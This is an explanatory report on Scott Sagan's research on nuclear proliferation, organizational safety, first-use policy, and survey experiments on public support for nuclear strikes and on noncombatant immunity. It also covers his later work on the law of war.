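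He found many examples of American officers who favored preventive nuclear war. Truman fired the commandant of the Air War College in 1950 for advocating it to the press. In 1953 General Nathan Twining warned that waiting for the Soviet arsenal to grow would leave American survival "to the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". The next year Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that he could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviets had "atomic plenty". Eisenhower rejected preventive war, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

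This history gives some support to both Sagan and Waltz. In Waltz's favor, no preventive war happened, and Eisenhower's reason for rejecting one was close to Waltz's point about occupation. But senior officers kept recommending preventive war after the Soviet Union had the bomb, when they should no longer have been tempted under Waltz's theory. The outcome depended on a civilian who could overrule them.

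Each side also needs a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Waltz thought such a force was easy to maintain, because nuclear weapons are small and a country can hide or move them. Sagan replied that protecting weapons costs money that the services would rather spend on more of them, and often requires new units that the old ones resist. In the mid-1950s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, where a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed them. It had even crowded the facilities on each base together to save money on pipelines and roads. Analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed out the danger, but SAC changed its plans only after they appealed over its objections to senior Air Force leaders. Similarly, the Navy's leaders did not want to pay for missile submarines,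 which became the least vulnerable part of the arsenal.

Waltz blamed the superpowers' enormous arsenals on "fuzzy thinking" about deterrence. Sagan asked why fuzzy thinking could not also produce an arsenal that was too easy to destroy. It could, but Waltz's argument requires only that an attacker have some doubt about destroying every enemy weapon. An attacker who is 90 percent sure of success still has a one-in-ten chance of losing a city, and few leaders would accept that risk.

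Sagan applied the conclusion of *The Limits of Safety* to the risk of accidental or unauthorized use by new nuclear states. They might have cruder weapons and less money for safety devices. United Nations inspectors who studied Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought that a rifle bullet might set it off. Waltz answered that a country with a few bombs can look after them more easily than a superpower with thousands, and has strong reasons to do so.

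David Karl made a related argument in *International Security*, which led to an exchange of letters with Sagan and Peter Feaver in 1997. Karl thought the pessimists were wrong to expect new nuclear states to repeat the superpowers' experience, because the new states had small, simple arsenals and kept them at low readiness. The pessimists answer that this low readiness may not last through a crisis, when a country afraid of losing its few weapons has a strong reason to assemble and disperse them quickly.

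Sagan and Karl were closer on policy than this suggests. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, weapon components stored away from missiles and aircraft, and civilians in charge of the warheads. He was less hopeful about American help for new nuclear states. He wrote that efforts to strengthen civilian control would probably work best "precisely where they are least needed". He thought sharing safety technology made sense as long as it did not convince a country that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert.

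### India and Pakistan

India tested five nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998. By the end of the month, Pakistan claimed to have tested six, five to match India's and one in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (2001), Sagan asked whether these weapons would bring stability or lead to nuclear war.

In 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and seized mountain positions near Kargil. India fought to retake them, and more than a thousand people probably died. Sagan saw the fighting as evidence against the optimists. Pakistan's army had started it partly because officers thought nuclear weapons would protect them from a large Indian counterattack, and it is still unclear how much the prime minister understood beforehand. Waltz emphasized how limited the fighting was. India did not send its army across the line, and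 neither side widened the war. He wrote that calling Kargil a war would require revising the definition of war.

The Kargil war was consistent with Waltz's central claim, because he had always allowed for small wars. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon* quotes him as saying that in a nuclear world "only limited wars can be fought". But the war is weaker evidence for his view that nuclear weapons make states cautious, since a state that had just tested them started the fighting.

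Sagan and Waltz also disagreed about the risk of preventive war. In 1965, Pakistan's military-led government attacked India to seize Kashmir before India finished building up its forces. Sagan thought Pakistan might reason the same way again if India pulled ahead in nuclear weapons and defenses. He also suspected that, during a huge military exercise in 1986–87, India's army chief had hoped to provoke a war that would give India a chance to destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. Waltz emphasized that this crisis, like later ones, ended without a major war.

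As evidence about safety, Sagan could cite an accident in January 2001, when a missile went off during an official inspection of an Indian factory and killed a man. The missile was a small conventional weapon, so the accident is better evidence of how the organization handled missiles than of the chance of a nuclear explosion. A few years without a nuclear war could not settle the debate, because Sagan predicted that deterrence would fail eventually, not immediately.

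### Why states build the bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan (1996) turned from the effects of proliferation to its causes. Most officials and scholars thought that states sought nuclear weapons when they faced a serious military threat and had no other way to meet it. Sagan called this the security model and added two other models.

The Soviet Union fits the security model well. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told his scientists, "Provide the bomb—it will remove a great danger from us." The Soviet bomb then worried Britain and France, so each new arsenal gave another state a reason to build one. The model implies that the United States should keep its promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons, including the option of using them first. It also explains why the Non-Proliferation Treaty can help, since a state may forgo the bomb if it is confident its neighbors will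 too. The nuclear powers' promise in the treaty to pursue disarmament hardly matters in this model.

Sagan thought the evidence that states build nuclear weapons for security was weaker than it looked. Leaders naturally say that they built the bomb for national security, and scholars often start from the decision to build it and look back for a threat that must have caused it.

He used India as his main case for the second model, domestic politics. He argued that if China's 1964 test had made an Indian bomb necessary, India would have rushed to build one or consistently sought protection from a nuclear power, but it did neither. Homi Bhabha, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building weapons but agreed to a project on "peaceful" explosives, which Bhabha's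 successor stopped. After that successor died in 1971, scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi, and India tested a device in May 1974.

Gandhi decided on the test with a small circle of advisers and scientists. The defense minister learned of the final decision ten days beforehand, and the military had no chance to say how a bomb would affect its war plans. Gandhi was also facing a recession, riots and a railroad strike. In a poll the next month, 90 percent of those who knew about the test said they were personally proud of it, and her support rose by a third. Sagan acknowledged that this does not prove she ordered the test to become more popular, because she never explained her decision. But domestic politics helps explain why India waited ten years after China's test and then acted less than three years after defeating Pakistan. The model's policy lesson is to strengthen domestic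 opponents of the bomb, for instance by publicizing its true cost or giving weapons scientists other prestigious work.

In Sagan's third model, the norms model, states build or reject nuclear weapons because of what the weapons symbolize. In the 1960s, France saw the bomb as a mark of a great power. Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet warheads in 1991, but by then keeping them would have put it in the company of states such as North Korea, and it gave them up. Supporters of the security model replied that Ukrainians did not see Russia as a major threat and had received American assurances. Moscow also still controlled the launch codes. Russia's later invasions make the decision look much riskier, but they are not evidence of what Ukraine's leaders believed in 1994. The norms model implies that the nuclear powers should take their own disarmament promises seriously.

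The 1996 article has remained influential. Arms Control Wonk called it a must-read in 2011 and gave Egypt as another country that the security model struggles to explain. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, disagrees with Sagan's two alternatives to the security model, concluding from a comparison of several cases that security concerns shape both domestic politics and norms. This is a useful warning against relying on norms alone to restrain an ally that faces a growing nuclear threat. But Sagan thought that each model, including security, explained some cases well and others badly, and he had not claimed that security was unimportant.

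### Threatening to use nuclear weapons first

The models can support opposite policies. A threat to use nuclear weapons first may reassure an ally, but it also signals to other countries that the weapons are useful. Sagan argued for narrower threats in two later articles.

"The Commitment Trap" (2000) concerned American officials' policy of deliberately leaving open whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan accepted that this might deter some attacks, but argued that if one came anyway, a president who had made the threat might feel bound to carry it out to protect the country's credibility. Suppose the threat cuts the chance of an attack from 10 to 8 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to an attack from 1 to 25 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use then rises from 0.1 to 2 percent.

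Sagan preferred to threaten a devastating conventional response to chemical or biological attacks, rather than a nuclear one. Defenders of nuclear threats cite the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of severe consequences if he used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq did not use them. An Iraqi minister later said that fear of nuclear retaliation was the reason. But the same warning covered Kuwait's oil fields, which Iraq burned, and Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons. Sagan's alternative is least convincing for a biological attack that kills as many people as a nuclear bomb.

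"The Case for No First Use" (2009) went further, arguing that the United States should declare that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Sagan thought that American conventional forces could deal with other threats, and that giving up first use would support efforts against proliferation. Opponents such as Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, and Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, saw value in keeping enemies uncertain. The policy could also worry an ally enough to build its own bomb, as Sagan's security model would predict. In 2010 the Obama administration did not adopt no first use, but it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even after a chemical or biological attack. It reserved the right to reconsider this promise if biological weapons became more dangerous.

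### Recent views

Sagan was pessimistic about proliferation, but he did not favor attacking countries that already had the bomb. In 2017 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that deterrence was still the best option for dealing with North Korea. Five years later he and Vipin Narang edited *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a book on how deterrence might work among today's nuclear states. Its title echoes a famous 1959 article by Albert Wohlstetter, who led the RAND study of SAC's bases. The opening chapter is about deterrence among several nuclear powers at once. For instance, weapons that India builds to deter China may also alarm Pakistan. Cimbala (2017) had likewise argued in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that both realism and rational deterrence theory leave out important parts of the problem.

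In December 2025 Sagan and Shreya Lad reviewed *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's film about American officials who have less than 20 minutes to respond to a missile of unknown origin. They wrote that viewers who took the film as a warning would get up "on the wrong side of the bed" (quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). They thought it got so many details wrong that viewers might learn dangerous lessons.

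Sagan explained his objections further in The Un-Diplomatic Podcast's *A House of Dynamite (2025) w/ Scott Sagan*, saying that no president would order nuclear strikes on vaguely defined enemies without knowing who had attacked. He also worried that the film would encourage faith in missile defense rather than disarmament. One of the hosts, Lyle Rubin, doubted that institutions were sane enough to justify Sagan's confidence in presidents. His doubt is fair, since Sagan's own research shows how badly organizations can perform under pressure. Still, a president choosing to attack several countries on a guess would be a much larger failure than a false alarm that readies bombers.

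His 2026 comments on Saudi Arabia concerned an earlier stage, when a country acquires technology that could later help it build a bomb. *Trump Nuclear Deal Could Let Saudis Enrich Fuel, Make Bombs* (Sanger and Broad, 2026) reports that the Trump administration announced a nuclear agreement on July 22 that could let the kingdom begin enriching uranium after two years. Enrichment produces reactor fuel, but enriching the uranium further can produce material for a weapon. The agreement also does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors broader access and applies to more than 140 other countries.

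Sagan was most concerned about the example that the US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement would set. According to CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times*, he told the newspaper that other exporters would make deals with their own friends, accepting "vague promises not to cheat" in place of strict inspections. The administration had not published the full text when he commented. The Arms Control Association's *US Saudi agreement civil nuclear cooperation* (2026) also calls the deal a dangerous precedent and says it will take effect after 90 days of congressional review unless Congress blocks or changes it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by Sanger and Broad, said that it upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

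## What did he find about ethics, law and public support for nuclear use?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. The United States lost a war in Vietnam without using one. Fear of retaliation only partly explains this restraint. In 1999 the political scientist Nina Tannenwald proposed another explanation, the nuclear taboo, a moral norm against any use of nuclear weapons, whatever the military advantages. Noncombatant immunity, a broader and much older norm in just war doctrine and the law of war, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

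Early research on the nuclear taboo mostly concerned presidents and their advisers. Sagan and his colleagues asked whether ordinary citizens shared it. This is hard to tell from a standard poll, because people who think nuclear weapons are immoral and people who think they are rarely useful will both say they oppose using them. The two groups should disagree only when a nuclear weapon would be more effective than the alternatives, so the researchers designed experiments that included such cases.

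### A laboratory in Syria

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory. The conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version a person read.

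About 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two strikes were equally likely to work, and about 51 percent did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work as the nuclear one. The groups read the same story apart from the odds of success, so military usefulness must have changed many people's minds. A strict taboo should have prevented most of that change, because people who hold one reject nuclear weapons without comparing results.

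Still, about four in five respondents avoided the nuclear strike when they had an equally good alternative. Press and colleagues found that opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This concern fits a moral prohibition less well than what some scholars call a tradition of non-use, which states keep up because it serves their interests.

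### Hiroshima in Iran

The next study began with the question of why American support for the bombing of Hiroshima had fallen. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs on Japan. By 2015, only 46 percent thought it had been right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Americans might have come to reject nuclear weapons, or they might have stopped being angry at Japan, which is now a close ally. None of the polls had asked people to choose between killing enemy civilians and losing large numbers of their own soldiers.

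Sagan and Valentino recreated that choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), using a YouGov survey of a representative sample of Americans conducted in July 2015. In the scenario, as described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), the United States catches Iran violating the nuclear agreement and imposes severe sanctions. Iran then attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. American air strikes destroy Iran's air force and nuclear facilities, but Iran refuses to surrender unconditionally, and an invasion stalls after 10,000 American soldiers have died.

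The president can push on to Tehran, at a cost of another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrendering. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill:

| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it to the invasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
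| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

Changing only the weapon from conventional to nuclear reduced support by about 11 percentage points, so some people did object to nuclear weapons as such. Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold reduced it by only about another 8 points. Two-thirds of respondents chose to deliberately kill 100,000 civilians with conventional weapons, which is perhaps the most troubling result for the principle of noncombatant immunity.

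Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike, even if they would have chosen differently. Just over 59 percent approved of each nuclear strike. Sagan called this the study's most shocking finding, since the larger strike would kill a hundred Iranian civilians for every American soldier saved. However, slightly less than half of respondents themselves preferred the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people.

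In another version of the story, respondents could choose a negotiated settlement, and 41.1 percent did, according to War on the Rocks. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favor nuclear use. Women were at least as willing as men, although they are usually less supportive of war in polls. Most who favored a nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. Noncombatant immunity is meant to rule out that reasoning, since it protects civilians whatever their rulers have done.

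Sagan and Valentino's 2019 study found a similar willingness to judge people by their side. Many Americans judged soldiers in an unjust war more harshly than soldiers in a just war who had behaved in the same way, and many would excuse war crimes by soldiers whose cause was just. The traditional doctrine, which Michael Walzer has defended, holds soldiers on both sides to the same rules. Walzer was one of three scholars who responded to the study in the journal that published it.

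### Other countries and opposing arguments

"Kettles of Hawks", which Sagan published in 2022 with Valentino and Janina Dill of Oxford, compared public support for nuclear use in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Majorities in these countries endorsed nuclear use when it was the most effective option, but support fell when many civilians would die. The study extended the finding about military usefulness beyond the United States. It also suggests that people care more about civilian deaths than the small drop in support in the Iran experiment implies.

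In all these experiments, people read a single account of the facts, but in a real crisis they would hear politicians, generals and activists contradict each other. So in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), Sagan and Valentino paired arguments for using nuclear weapons with arguments against. They concluded that a message against nuclear use works best if it tells people something they had not considered, seems relevant to the situation, and remains persuasive after people hear a counter-argument.

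Most messages had little effect once people had heard the other side. The exception was the warning that American nuclear use might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that this warning still reduced support after a rebuttal, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. This supports what Press and his co-authors inferred in 2013 from the reasons opponents gave. It also gives opponents of nuclear use a practical reason to raise the risk of setting a precedent first, even if their own objection is moral.

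### Did the questions produce the answers?

Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts and Alexander Montgomery of Reed College, Sagan's former student, thought the Iran study was wrong about Americans' views. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated a key part of the experiment with changes. When they let people answer in their own words, most rejected both the invasion and the attack on the city, preferring to negotiate, withdraw or bomb military targets. Many could not believe that the United States would even consider attacking a city.

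Over 80 percent agreed strongly or somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack, and those who agreed were less likely to approve the strike. UMass Amherst reports that people were much less likely to support the strike if the researchers first asked them to think about law and ethics. This does not necessarily contradict the 2025 finding that legal arguments do little, because the two studies tested different things. Carpenter and Montgomery reminded people of a rule, and nobody argued against it. Sagan and Valentino tested whether legal arguments still worked when someone argued against them, as would happen in a war.

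Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found in *Breaking Bad?* that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the law. People who had just considered bombing an Iranian city were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase support for war crimes, so publicity about shocking findings may lead later surveys to find more support.

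Sagan and Valentino defended their conclusion in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, an exchange with their critics published later in the same issue. They pointed out that their claim was only about what Americans would support "when provoked, and in conditions where saving U.S. soldiers is at stake". Someone can sincerely believe that attacking civilians is wrong and still give up that belief when the alternative is 20,000 dead Americans, so a general question about civilians cannot show whether the belief would hold in that situation.

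The open-ended answers are better evidence of what Americans want, while the forced choice is better evidence of what they might accept from a president who claimed to have only two options. Presidents sometimes present choices that way. Truman's defenders have long said he had to choose between the bomb and an invasion, although he could also have offered Japan different surrender terms or waited for the Soviet Union to enter the war. Carpenter and Montgomery's results suggest that public support would depend heavily on whether anyone influential pointed out the other options.

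### From surveys to real wars

Sagan and Valentino acknowledged that a news story cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. They expected a real war to make people more willing to kill, so they called their experiment a conservative test. Anger and fear could plausibly have that effect, but real wars also bring pictures of burned children and protests from allies, which could make people less willing. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the fictional scenarios lacked real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons, which people heard as part of a bitter partisan contest.

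Other researchers have found high support using different designs. Schwartz (2024) started from a prediction in NSC 68, a 1950 American policy document, that foreigners would object to American nuclear use more than Americans would. His surveys in the United States and India varied which country carried out the strike. In Lawfare, he reports that 37 to 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and that people were no more supportive when their own government did it. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about a war with Russia or China.

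*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes experiments in which nearly 3,000 Americans responded to variations of Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario. Participants' choices depended on context, political identity, punitive attitudes and personal quirks, and showed no general human approach to nuclear weapons. This is a reason not to read 59 percent as a forecast or assume that leaders in a deep crisis would be reliably cautious.

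A taboo against using nuclear weapons could still be strong in the White House even if it is weak among voters. Reid Pauly, who has written with Sagan, studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The surveys can support Sagan and Valentino's narrower conclusion that public opinion would probably not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb, but they don't measure how likely a president is to want to.

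### The nuclear necessity principle

Sagan also worked on rules that would limit war planners regardless of public opinion. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2017), he described just war doctrine as a set of philosophical principles that most states aspire to. These include not starting wars of aggression, distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

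Sagan and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, doubted that these principles meant much in actual nuclear planning (Lewis and Sagan 2016). They accepted that a single explosion against a ship at sea or an isolated desert target might meet strict ethical and legal standards. But they called such cases mostly imaginary, because the more likely kinds of nuclear attack would kill great numbers of innocent people.

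Under their proposed nuclear necessity principle, the United States would never target civilians and would not use a nuclear weapon against any military target that conventional weapons could destroy. Unlike a no-first-use policy, the principle would also limit retaliation after a nuclear attack, but it would not by itself rule out using a nuclear weapon first against a military target that nothing else could destroy.

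The Syrian laboratory from the 2013 experiment shows how the principle would work. If conventional and nuclear missiles each have a 90 percent chance of destroying it, the principle forbids the nuclear strike. If the conventional chance is only 45 percent, the answer depends on what "could destroy" means. If each conventional strike had an independent 45 percent chance, four would have about a 91 percent chance of success (1 − 0.55⁴). That might be good enough if there were time for all four and the terrorists could not move the weapon. But if the first strike failed because the laboratory was too deep underground, the next three would probably fail too. Sagan had identified the same problem of shared causes in his work on redundancy.

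Planners would therefore need to decide how reliable a conventional attack must be, and an officer who wanted to keep the nuclear option could set that standard very high. Even if only a nuclear weapon would work, the attack would have to satisfy proportionality. Destroying the laboratory might justify some civilian deaths, but the case for attacking would be much weaker if the laboratory were under a city.

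### Nuclear plans and the law of war

In 2013 the US government declared that its nuclear plans would follow the law of armed conflict, including the principles of distinction and proportionality. In "The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine" (2021), Sagan and Allen Weiner, a lawyer who teaches with him, argued that this rules out attacks aimed at civilians and the strategy of keeping a small arsenal to threaten enemy cities. They also argued that the duty to take precautions requires commanders to use a conventional weapon, or the least powerful nuclear weapon, that would be effective against a lawful target. On their reading, existing law already requires much of the necessity principle, which had been a policy proposal.

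The conclusion is close to the counterforce strategy that Sagan favored in 1989, though he now gave legal reasons for it. It does not make nuclear war humane, because attacks on military targets alone could still kill millions of people, as with the 1961 war plan. The principle of proportionality could therefore forbid many attacks that the principle of distinction allows.

Several former senior officials responded to the article in *International Security* that fall. A central issue was whether the law permits belligerent reprisal, an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. For example, the United States might destroy a Russian city after Russia destroyed an American one. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids reprisals against civilians, but the United States never ratified it and has long maintained that the treaty's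 new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons.

The case for keeping the option is partly legal and partly strategic. A treaty rule can bind states that reject the treaty if it has become customary law, but that normally requires widespread practice by states that accept it as law. Such a custom is hard to prove when a leading nuclear power objects. Britain also reserved a right of reprisal when it ratified the protocol. Strategically, an enemy might be less afraid to attack American cities if it knew that its own were safe.

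Sagan and Weiner replied in "Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?" that the prohibition on reprisals against civilians is now part of customary law and binds the United States too. Without such reprisals, the president could still attack an enemy's forces, military leaders and other lawful targets. This answers the strategic worry well, since few rulers would take comfort in their cities surviving if they lost their army and perhaps their lives. The legal claim is less secure, because the states whose practice would matter most are those with nuclear weapons.

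Sagan and Weiner also applied their view to particular cases. With Katherine McKinney, they argued in 2020 that the bombing of Hiroshima would be illegal today. The next year, in the *Washington Post*, the two called it lunacy for the United States to say it could answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons.

In December 2025 Sagan and Dill published "Creeds and Contestation", an article on how American nuclear doctrine and legal doctrine influence each other. The reprisal dispute includes examples of both kinds of influence. The government's wish to protect its nuclear plans shaped its view of what the 1977 treaty covered, and its 2013 commitment later brought legal language into those plans. The article appeared in a special issue of *Security Studies* on ethics, law and nuclear weapons, which they edited.

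Sagan is now writing a book on ethics and nuclear weapons for Cambridge University Press. CISAC's *Scott Sagan named Inaugural Harry Frank Guggenheim Fellow for Nuclear Ethics* reports that he will work on it during his 2026–27 fellowship at the Carnegie Council. He plans to test the manuscript at workshops with philosophers, political scientists, lawyers, former American policymakers and NATO officials. The questions he has named include how just war doctrine and the laws of armed conflict apply to the choice of nuclear targets, and whether a state is ever justified in attacking the nuclear program of a country that is trying to get the bomb.
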